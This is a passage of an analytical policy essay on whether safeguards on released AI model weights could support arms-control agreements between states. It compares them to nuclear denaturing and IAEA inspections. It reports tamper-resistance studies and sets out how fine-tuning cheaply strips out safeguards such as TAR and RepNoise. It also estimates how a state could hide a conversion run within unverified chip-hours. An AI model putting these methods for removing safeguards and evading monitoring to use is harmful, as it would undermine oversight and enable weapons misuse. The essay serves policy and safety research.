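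OpenAI had also removed some biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data, cutting several datasets roughly in half. This seems to have had no effect, since gpt-oss was as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with about the same general ability and no such cut. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was a much stronger measure, so the two results are compatible.

The team trained the model to hack using 264 puzzles from security competitions, but it hardly improved. Its scores on professional-level puzzles stayed within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Other methods, such as having the model imitate successful solutions or choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional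 puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group applied the absolute test and placed the converted model below the "High" threshold. On the marginal test, OpenAI decided that the release would add only a little to the biological ability of released models. It had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so the converted gpt-oss probably looked further ahead of them than it was. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

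### Why stronger models may fail the same test

OpenAI's result depended heavily on how good the model was before conversion. Most of the model's failures in hacking had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have since improved these skills for ordinary commercial reasons. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but Kimi K3 needed no special conversion.

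In biology, the margin was smaller even in 2025. That July, a month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If released models trail closed ones in biology by roughly the delay Raschka measured, some have probably passed that level by now.

The study may also have underestimated what a state could do with gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were fairly small and that more pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have helped. A government could do that and add its secret data. Any developer's estimate of W is therefore a lower bound for a state.

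The marginal test has a different flaw, because each release raises B for the next one. If ε is 3 points, ten successive models could each add 3 points and pass, but together raise the ability of released models by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

A consistent sceptic would keep a model's weights private if it failed the absolute test. Wallace and colleagues, whose work is the leading example of the sceptics' approach, are less willing to give up on release. They expect that even small released models may eventually reach "High", and suggest that continuing to release models safely will probably require new methods, including ways to prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. Their examples are TAR and the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues, which are safeguards of the kind sceptics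 distrust.

### The case for openness

People who favour open release have a separate objection. They fear that compulsory safeguards would burden researchers and smaller countries without constraining the major powers.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples of the open AI work Mozilla wants to protect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and code. Mozilla argues that none of these groups could have rented what they needed.

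Research also benefits from released weights. One AISI team's work partly depends on access to them, and Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Tamper resistance could hinder this work, because a researcher who retrains a model to see how it fails is doing much the same thing as an attacker.

The burden would depend on the safeguard. Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, although a small developer would still need experts to decide what to remove. TAR reduced general ability far more than filtering did. Casper and colleagues think the specialised equipment for hardware locks may be prohibitive for developers with few resources. A rule could exempt models with a low W, such as a cassava classifier and probably most speech models, but this would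 not help a country that wants its own strong general model.

The complaint about the major powers is harder to answer, because the United States and China can turn to domestic developers, and a safeguard on released weights does not affect the original models those developers keep private. Xi Jinping, China's president, called in 2026 for open source and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI", according to Scientific American. China's developers benefit from that position, but governments with little computing power of their own may well agree with it.

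Some of those governments may want the military uses too. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) recommends open source to middle powers as a way to gain influence, and its foreword praises Ukraine for using digital technology and AI to serve its people and "defend the country". A released model that is easy to convert is an advantage for a state in Ukraine's position, and a treaty that made conversion hard would help whichever side already had its own model.

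### Safeguards for weaker adversaries

Defenders of safeguards can reply that most of the harm safeguards might prevent would come from individuals and small groups, and that stopping states was never the main purpose.

Much of the policy work fits this reply. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), announced a project on how malicious actors, especially non-state groups, might get access to AI. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) also concentrates on non-state groups. Even OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology depends on whether a model would help novices create known threats, so a model could fall short of it and still be useful to a weapons laboratory.

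The reply is a good defence of safeguards in general. But anyone who uses it to defend a treaty between states concedes most of the sceptics' case, because only the duty of good conduct is left. Governments might find that duty fairly easy to keep, since breaking it would bring little military benefit, but they would learn nothing from it about each other's armed forces.

The reply also leaves out the states in between. Many governments have more money than a terrorist group but few AI specialists and little computing power, so a strong safeguard could be a real obstacle for them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has pointed out that open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete in AI-enabled capabilities. If safeguards worked only against weaker states, a treaty that relied on safeguards would leave the strongest states almost as free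 as before, and the weaker ones would have good reason to ask for something in return.

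## The view that costly conversion helps an agreement even if it stays possible

A government with enough time and money can probably convert any released model, as sceptics argue, but how much of each it needs may still matter. Nuclear arms control has long relied on barriers that a determined state could overcome, and the people who run it care a great deal whether overcoming them would take a week or a year.

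A safeguard that makes conversion costly could help an agreement in three ways. Delay gives other governments time to respond. A longer effort is also usually larger, so those governments are more likely to detect it. And a state may decide not to start if it expects to lose more from exposure than it would gain from the converted model. A safeguard can bring one of these benefits without the others. For example, a year's work by a few people in one building is slow but hard to detect, and detection does not deter states unless a penalty follows.

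### Denatured fuel

The closest precedent is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for the international control of atomic energy that the US government published in 1946. The report says that peaceful and military work with uranium and plutonium are interchangeable for much of their course, so a promise not to build bombs would, by itself, depend on good faith. It rejects inspection alone as a solution, citing an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Under its plan, an international authority would carry out the dangerous work and leave the safe work to nations. The plan also required danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations to act, which is the original form of the argument that delaying conversion helps an agreement.

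The committee hoped to widen the range of safe work by denaturing nuclear fuel, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but makes poor bomb material. Because isotopes of one element have the same chemistry, separating them again requires a large industrial plant. Denatured fuel is much like the tamper-resistant models that developers want to make, in that it is fully useful to civilians but slow to convert to military use. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a state that diverted the fuel of one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

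Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, were more cautious in a statement that the Department of State released that April. They estimated a delay of one to three years for a state that had to build a separation plant, but only some months for a state that already had one. They said it would be unwise to count on even a year unless other nations had reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. So the delay depended on what the state had already built as well as on the fuel.

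The idea failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a high proportion of the unwanted isotopes. The yield was below 20 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The government has released few other facts, and *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?* (Jones 2013) describes a continuing controversy over the details. The case against the idea does not depend on that test, because virtually any mix of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*. Even if the chain reaction starts at the worst possible moment, a fairly simple device would yield one or a few kilotons.

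Weapons designers had found that they did not need to remove the denaturant. The US government kept the 1962 result secret until 1977, so other governments could have relied until then on a delay that American designers knew did not exist. A state that discovered a quick way to convert safeguarded models would have the same reason to keep it secret.

Denaturing has worked better for uranium. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, is uranium-235 diluted with the much more common uranium-238, and a state has to enrich it further before it can make a bomb. But enrichment plants have shrunk since the 1940s. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) quotes Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year could fit in about 500 square metres and run on less than 100 kilowatts. Dilution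 still delays a state that wants a bomb, but how long depends on whether inspectors can find hidden centrifuges. The 1946 committee had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would shift, and that nobody should trust a control agency unable to keep re-examining it.

### Conversion times and inspection intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspection timetable on the argument from delay. It defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The table gives the estimates of conversion time from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), next to the detection goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition. These goals determine how often inspectors visit states where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

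| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in oxides, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The conversion times assume that the state's factories exist, its engineers have practised on dummy parts, and the rest of the bomb is ready. The times therefore include only the work that the state cannot do until it has the material.

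Cochran found that the IAEA's shortest estimate fits the history of the Hiroshima bomb, since Los Alamos must have made its last uranium parts in nine days or less in 1945. But the detection goal for the same material is a month, so a state could finish the parts between two inspections. Even if inspectors noticed in time, the IAEA could hardly report to the UN Security Council before the state had finished. Inspections have also been less frequent than the goals imply, because the IAEA is short of money and member states resist.

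Cochran proposed forbidding states without nuclear weapons from holding the materials with the shortest conversion times or running the plants that make them. Similarly, if a type of released AI model takes only days to convert, inspections cannot come often enough to help, and the parties to an AI agreement would have to restrict the release itself.

Negotiators judged the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran largely by how much it lengthened "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Before an interim deal in 2013 this was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), and the 2015 deal raised it to about twelve. The extra months came from limits that inspectors could check: no more than 5,060 centrifuges in operation, a stockpile equivalent to no more than 300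 kilograms of uranium gas, and enrichment to no more than 3.67%. Supporters valued the year because it gave other governments time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by June 2020 the estimate had fallen to three to six months.

Breakout time measures a state's capacity, not its intent. In 2020 the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, although it could have produced the material much faster than before. The Arms Control Association says breakout estimates tend to make the danger look closer than it is. One untested bomb has limited value, so a state would probably want several, which would take longer. It would also have to turn the material into a weapon, which former US officials thought might take Iran another year.

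### How much delay a safeguarded model could provide

A state can copy a converted model, so getting several takes no longer than getting one. A government can also do more of the work in advance than a bomb-builder can. It can practise on older models that have the same safeguard, or try to restore a civilian skill that a developer has blocked. If the agreement bans only military models, all of this may be legal. The government's engineers can learn which attack works and write the software, leaving only the final run on military data. Defeating the safeguard may have taken two years of research, but the time from the first prohibited step to a finished military model could be a few days. By the IAEA's reasoning, negotiators should base their plans on the shorter period.

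A safeguard may make conversion more expensive without making it take longer. Suppose it forced a state to use as much computing as OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b, 2.1 million chip-hours. This would take about 88 days on 1,000 chips, but less than 9 days on 10,000 if the work divided evenly. Either way, it would cost about $4 million. Estimating the delay therefore requires knowing how many chips the state can use, as well as how many dollars or FLOP conversion takes. Work that has to happen in sequence is harder to speed up. Fine-tuning steps must follow one another, but Casper and colleagues think thousands of them may take only minutes. A field trial that has to finish before engineers can plan the next one would be a better source of delay.

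The IAEA's estimates of conversion times have also been unusually stable. Those in its 2022 glossary match the ones Cochran discussed in 2005, and they rest on decades of experience with metal and chemistry. By contrast, the claimed resistance of TAR, an AI safeguard, fell from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds between two versions of one paper. An agency that relied on such figures would need its own staff to keep attacking the safeguards, much as the United States reportedly ran Iranian-type centrifuges to check its breakout estimates.

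The argument from delay is stronger when applied to the work that follows conversion. Before a converted model is of much military use, the armed forces have to connect it to sensors and command systems, test it, and train people to use it, which could easily take longer than the conversion. But the safeguard does not cause this delay, and an army could do much of the work with a permitted model and swap in the converted one later.

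Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar argument to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Construction is a reasonable basis for a notice period because it is slow and hard to hide, but a state that converts a released model may already have all the buildings it needs.

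### The chance of detection

A simple model shows how delay and detection interact. Suppose that other governments have a probability q of discovering a secret conversion in any given month, and that the months are independent. If the conversion takes T months, the chance that they discover it before it is finished is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With q at 5%, they would catch a one-week effort about 1% of the time and a one-year effort about 46% of the time. The table shows how these rates change with q.

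| Monthly chance of detection | One week | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 1% | 14% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 49% | 93% |

Delay alone raises the chance of detection slowly. At 5% a month, a conversion would have to last nearly four years for that chance to reach 90%. A patient state might also use the extra time to work more discreetly, using fewer chips and people. It would be safer working for a year with a 0.5% monthly chance of detection than for three months at 5%.

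The formula is generous to the inspectors, because it counts a discovery on the last day as a success. If other governments need R months to respond, only discoveries in the first T − R months are useful:

P_useful = 1 − (1 − q)^(T − R), or zero if T is no longer than R

With q at 5% and a response time of three months, the useful chance is 37% for a one-year conversion, 5% for a four-month one, and zero for any that takes three months or less.

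The chances of discovery in different months are probably not independent either. An intelligence service with no source inside a programme in January is unlikely to have one in June. Suppose there is an even chance that the service has a source. With one, it has a 10% chance of discovering the conversion each month, and without one it has no chance. The chance of discovery in the first month is still 5%, but the chance over a year falls from 46% to 36%, and it can never exceed 50% however long the conversion takes.

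Closer monitoring also brings more false alarms. The advisers who drew up the IAEA's detection goals in the 1970s treated the false-alarm rate as a quantity to set along with the chance of detection. If an agreement had 30 members, each checked monthly, and innocent civilian work set off an alarm in 1% of checks, there would be a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. After a few false alarms, governments might be slow to act on a real violation.

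### Costs that leave traces

The monthly chance of detection depends heavily on how much the state must spend on conversion. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing. When a state copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was and the download was legal, so there is nothing missing for inspectors to find.

Compute is the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because advanced chips are scarce and countable. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, since secret data centres may be hard to detect. Each data centre would keep a register of its work. Inspectors would check the register and confirm that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

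Detecting work by the compute it uses is more promising for large training runs than for conversion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, to leave smaller activities alone. Even training gpt-oss-120b from start to finish would have taken 5,000 chips less than three weeks. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, and that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training. They also doubt that inspectors could identify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. The compute used for conversion would stand out only if a safeguard made conversion almost as large a job as training a new model.

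A state that has to collect rare data leaves a trace. New laboratory experiments require equipment and a site, and photographing a particular launcher from the air requires an aircraft and the launcher itself. But a state that already has the data in an archive only has to copy it, and armed forces photograph launchers for many other reasons. Data filtering might therefore expose a new weapons programme but do little to expose an established one.

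Staff are probably the best source of evidence. Of the six ways of checking compliance that Baker and colleagues describe, three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation, while the methods based on chips and sensors still need much research. The effectiveness of the three human methods is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If defeating a safeguard took fifty specialists a year, a foreign intelligence service would have fifty people to approach, whereas defeating one that took 10,000 chips for a week might involve only a handful.

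Testing exposes nuclear programmes because an explosion shakes the ground, and an international network of sensors detects the shaking. But a state can test a converted language model mostly by asking it questions on a private computer. A model that guides weapons needs trials with real equipment. Outsiders can sometimes see these trials, but they may not be able to tell what software the equipment was running.

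Two safeguards that are equally expensive to overcome can therefore differ greatly in how much they help inspectors. One that forces a state to recruit specialists and run new experiments should help more than one that only uses up chip-hours.

### When exposure would deter

The IAEA's model agreement with members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Cochran quotes, aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". On a simple calculation of expected costs, that requires

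P × L > G

where L is the penalty if others discover the violation and G is what the state gains from it. With a 5% monthly chance of detection, the penalty for a one-year conversion must be more than 2.2 times the gain. For a one-week conversion it must be about 85 times the gain.

These figures assume that the state keeps what it gained even after discovery. If the other parties could take it away, the condition would be P × L > (1 − P) × G, and the penalty for the one-year conversion would only have to be 1.2 times the gain. Governments can sometimes destroy nuclear plants. In June 2025, Israeli and US bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants. But the owner of a finished model can keep copies of the file in several places, so the stricter condition applies to conversion, unless discovery comes before the work is done.

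Penalties may also be weak. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement could not switch off each other's computing, so the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. That damage might outweigh a modest military advantage, but it would hardly outweigh one that a government expected to decide a war.

Suspicion also does not guarantee that inspectors will learn more. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the day before the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had also not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United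 States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Baker and colleagues point out that an AI agreement could make a state's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. The other parties would then not have to prove what the state was hiding, but they would still need a penalty strong enough to make the state cooperate.

A strong safeguard can increase the gain from cheating. If anyone could convert a released model in a week, a state that cheated would have only a short lead, because its rivals could do the same soon after finding out. If conversion took a year, a state that finished in secret might stay ahead for most of the next year. Rivals could shorten that lead by rehearsing conversion in advance, but to their neighbours they would look much like governments preparing to cheat.

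## How much the best safeguards cost a well-funded state to undo

Most supporters of safeguards agree with sceptics that a state could convert any released model if it spent enough, but the two sides disagree about how much it would have to spend. Independent tests show fairly clearly what it costs to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The cost of undoing data filtering is less certain and mostly has to be estimated by arithmetic.

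### Two early retests

Two teams published tests of existing safeguards in the winter of 2024–25, and neither was hostile to the idea. One included Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. The other included Domenic Rosati and tested eight safeguards, including his own, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful answers into noise.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR, the method that rehearses attacks during training. They repeated the developers' own attacks on the released protected models five times each, using the same data and code and varying only the order of the training examples. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. In the retest, at two of the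 three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left it almost as harmful as the unprotected model.

TAR did no better. Its developers had reported that two of the three biosecurity attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the retest, all three attacks raised the model's score above 60% in at least one run. The model scored about 70% before TAR was applied, and random guessing would give 25%.

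TAR looked stronger than it was because its developers reported an average over 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 of which used the same method and data with different settings. A state would use only the run that worked. Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless text largely restored the knowledge both safeguards had suppressed, so that knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. It tested them with 11 attacks, five that change only the prompt and six that change the model's activations or weights. The table shows five of the eight methods. The conversation score measures how well the model answers ordinary open-ended questions before any attack.

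| Safeguard | Hazardous biology before attack (%) | After the best attack on activations or weights (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks in this study used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted best, but the model it protected often struggled to write fluent sentences, which makes its resistance much less impressive. The two teams' results on TAR are compatible, because it mostly withstood 16 steps in this study and failed somewhere before 1,000 steps, the most that Qi and colleagues used.

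### TamperBench and later tests

A defender could still say of both studies that the testers had chosen unlucky settings, or that another model would have done better. *TamperBench*, which appeared in February 2026, addressed much of this by testing many settings and models. It ran nine attacks on 21 models of up to 8 billion weights, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. The attacks included training on harmful examples, on harmless ones and in other languages, as well as interfering with the model's internal activations.

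Each attacked model received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered harmful requests. The score kept for each pair was the highest one at which the model's general-knowledge score had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, Qwen3-8B would look very harmful after one attack that cut its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%, though a model in that state would be little use to anyone.

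All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under their worst attacks, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected. TAR again did best among these, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. It also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, though part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. CRL, a descendant of circuit breaking, lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26 when the fine-tuning was harmless but made no difference when it was malicious.

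The team then applied seven defences to three models itself. None withstood the full set of attacks. Some did well against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned its settings. So these defences can protect a careless user or hinder a weak attacker without being much of an obstacle to a government.

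*TamperBench* tested only refusals, which matter less to a state than knowledge does. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured knowledge of hazardous biology instead, and checked the model every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. Their score at each check is

(1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × accuracy on general questions

averaged over the attack. A model does well only by staying both ignorant and useful. Of eleven models, the one with TAR came last, at 0.145. The best of the three protected models scored 0.321. It had gone through latent adversarial training, which rehearses disturbances to a model's activations. A similar model with no special protection scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test that gap means nothing. The ranking also favours models that never knew much biology, which may be why an unprotected model from Microsoft came first.

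Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some defences were weak even when nobody retrained the model.

Each attack that Dahlgren and Muhamed ran used about 8 million tokens. That takes one H100 chip roughly 15 minutes on a model with 8 billion weights. So the computing needed to undo safeguards added after pretraining costs a state almost nothing.

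### Pricing the strongest result

The strongest published result is for data filtering. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The paper's longest attack ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for the longest in the ten earlier studies it reviewed.

A standard rule gives the computing that such an attack takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

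N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change. With 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An H100 can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, about 40% of its advertised speed. The attack would therefore take one chip just under nine hours. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss, it would cost $17.

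The real attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a later model than the H100. That is 34 chip-hours, or around $70 at the same hourly price, and it may have covered four fine-tuning runs.

By the same rule, training the model on 550 billion tokens took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the attack used about 0.05% of that. The developers' count is higher, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, because their software repeated some calculations to save memory.

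The $17 is the cost of the largest attack the researchers tried, not a measured cost of breaking the safeguards. The true cost may be lower, or higher if the safeguards still held at the end of the test.

The cost of undoing the filter cannot be very high, though. Training the same model from scratch on unfiltered data took 15,632 H100-hours, or about $31,000. A state would never need to pay more than that to get an equivalent model, so undoing the filter costs between a few dollars and $31,000. No safeguard on a model this small, however effective, could impose a cost that a government would notice.

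### The same sum for a frontier-size model

A state would want to convert a much larger model. Suppose a released model has 3 trillion weights, about as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Very large models usually use only some of their weights for each token, and N should count only those. If this model uses 100 billion weights per token and has 30 trillion tokens of training data, training would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 12.5 million H100-hours, and cost $25 million. The per-token weight count and the amount of training data are guesses and do not come from Moonshot.

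The cost of attacking a filtered version depends on how resistance grows with model size, which nobody has established. The table covers several possibilities.

| Assumption about resistance | Tokens in the attack | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as for the small model | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 125 | $250 |
| Same share of the training data (0.05%) | 16 billion | 1 × 10²² | 6,800 | $14,000 |
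| Ten times that share | 160 billion | 1 × 10²³ | 68,000 | $140,000 |
| A hundred times that share | 1.6 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ | 680,000 | $1.4 million |
| As much as training from scratch | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 12.5 million | $25 million |

Very large models also tend to run less efficiently, because the chips spend time exchanging data, so the true hours might be double. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight also needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 48 terabytes here, which would fill 600 H100s. A lone misuser could not get that many chips, but a state that had them could finish the 16-billion-token attack in about 11 hours.

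There is little evidence on which row is right, and most of it concerns other safeguards. *TamperBench* reports a few attacks on ordinary models with 32 and 70 billion weights. Attacks using 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative. Their larger size did not protect these models. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found no relation between size and resistance, but their largest models had only 8 billion weights.

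The proof by Rosati and colleagues implies that undoing safeguards that slow down learning would still take only a small fraction of the compute used to train the model. They recommend that researchers look to cryptography and changes in model architecture instead.

Filtering could behave differently. Results from protein models and text models conflict, and *Deep Ignorance* leaves the question to later work. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise in the computing cost cannot be ruled out, but a small defence ministry could still afford it.

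### Smaller than anything an agreement would monitor

A conversion that used a lot of compute might at least attract attention, whether or not it was expensive. Scher and Thiergart base one of their main examples on a cap on the compute used in a training run, and leave the parties to agree on the number. Thresholds that governments have already set give some idea of what it might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

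Baker and colleagues' standard of thousands of chips for several months is in the same range. If it means 2,000 H100s for three months, it comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the European figure.

The attack that used the same share of training data as in *Deep Ignorance* would be about 600 times too small to reach that level, and the attack that used a hundred times that share would still be six times too small. A safeguard would have to make converting this hypothetical model take about 35% as much compute as its original training for the conversion to show up. The largest attack on the filtered research model took 0.05% of the compute used to train that model.

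Negotiators would have to set a lower limit, below 10²² FLOP, to catch the 16-billion-token attack. That is less than half the compute used to train the small research model. Inspectors would then have to check a great deal of ordinary university and company work.

Inspectors checking data centres' registers of chip-hours could easily miss such an attack. A centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors verified 99.9% of them, 88,000 would remain unverified, enough to carry out the 16-billion-token attack twelve times. Inspectors might well detect a secret attempt to train a frontier model this way, but to detect a conversion, their accounting would have to be far more precise than seems realistic.

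### Costs outside the sum

A state would pay for the compute used in failed runs as well as in the successful one. *TamperBench* tried 40 settings for each of nine attacks. If a state searched as thoroughly, its 360 runs would cost about $5 million at $14,000 each. In practice it would do most of the searching with short runs or smaller models and pay much less.

Staff would probably cost more than computing. Ten specialists working for six months, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, would cost $1.5 million. That is more than the compute for any attack in the table except training from scratch. Few governments would have trouble paying this, but some would struggle to find ten specialists.

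The cost of evaluation is easy to overlook. A multiple-choice test of hazardous biology costs almost nothing to run, but passing it does not show that a model can help with a weapon. To find that out, an expert has to read long answers and find the mistakes, and a laboratory may have to test some of the advice. A state would have to do much of this with any model, including one with no safeguard.

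Undoing filtering also takes data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. The dollar cost alone would be a thousand times the $17 of compute. Nobody knows how much the quality of the data affects the result.

The amount of text an attacker needs could matter too. The papers in that experiment come to about 150 million tokens, and the researchers trained on them twice. If resistance grew in proportion to the training data, an attack on the frontier-size model would need 16 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the size of that collection. Repeating the same papers that often would probably have diminishing returns. A state could have other models rewrite the papers in many forms, as EdgeRunner did with its military documents, or draw on its own archive. Still, the need for so much text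 is the best reason to think that filtering might cost some governments more than the compute figures suggest.

### Tests that would change the verdict

On present evidence, a state with chips, specialists and an archive of relevant data could undo any safeguard tested so far for a few million dollars at most, and usually for far less. That estimate would be too low if resistance grew steeply with model size, or if the data proved much harder to replace than the computing.

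Testers could settle much of this question by training filtered models of at least three sizes and increasing the attack on each until the missing ability returned. They would report the lowest cost of a successful attack, not the average, and count an attack only if the model remained useful afterwards. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, an attack as large as the original training run would cost about $31,000, so a university could afford to find the point at which the safeguard fails. Finding enough suitable text would be harder.

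A test can use a modest set of attacks if they are chosen with some care. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked. But fine-tuning attacks differed considerably even from one another, so a test would need several of them.

It would also help to report the result together with its limits. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover better tools or more time. A rating for a released model could state the chips, data and staff that the attackers had. The present rating for filtering would be something like 300 million tokens of published papers, used by a few researchers with two chips.

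At best, a safeguard would make converting the frontier-size model take as much compute as training it again. The conversion would then cost $25 million and be large enough to monitor. A government with 10,000 H100s could still finish it in about 52 days if it had the data and already knew how to use it.

The experiment would therefore be most informative if it varied the attackers' data more than their compute. One group would get unpublished expert material and another only the open literature, with the same chips and time. If both succeeded, filtering would do little against any state. If only the group with expert material succeeded, filtering could hold back governments that have no weapons programme of their own, and the estimate of a few million dollars would apply only to governments that have one.

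## Whether distillation gets round safeguards on the weights

Those estimates assume that the state works on the protected model's weights. It could instead use distillation, which means training a different model on the protected model's answers. The new model does not use the protected model's weights, so it lacks any safeguard that exists only in them.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. A typical project has four steps:

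1. Collect a large set of questions or tasks.
2. Have the teacher answer them, if possible writing out its reasoning.
3. Throw away the answers that are wrong, useless or refusals.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The last step minimises

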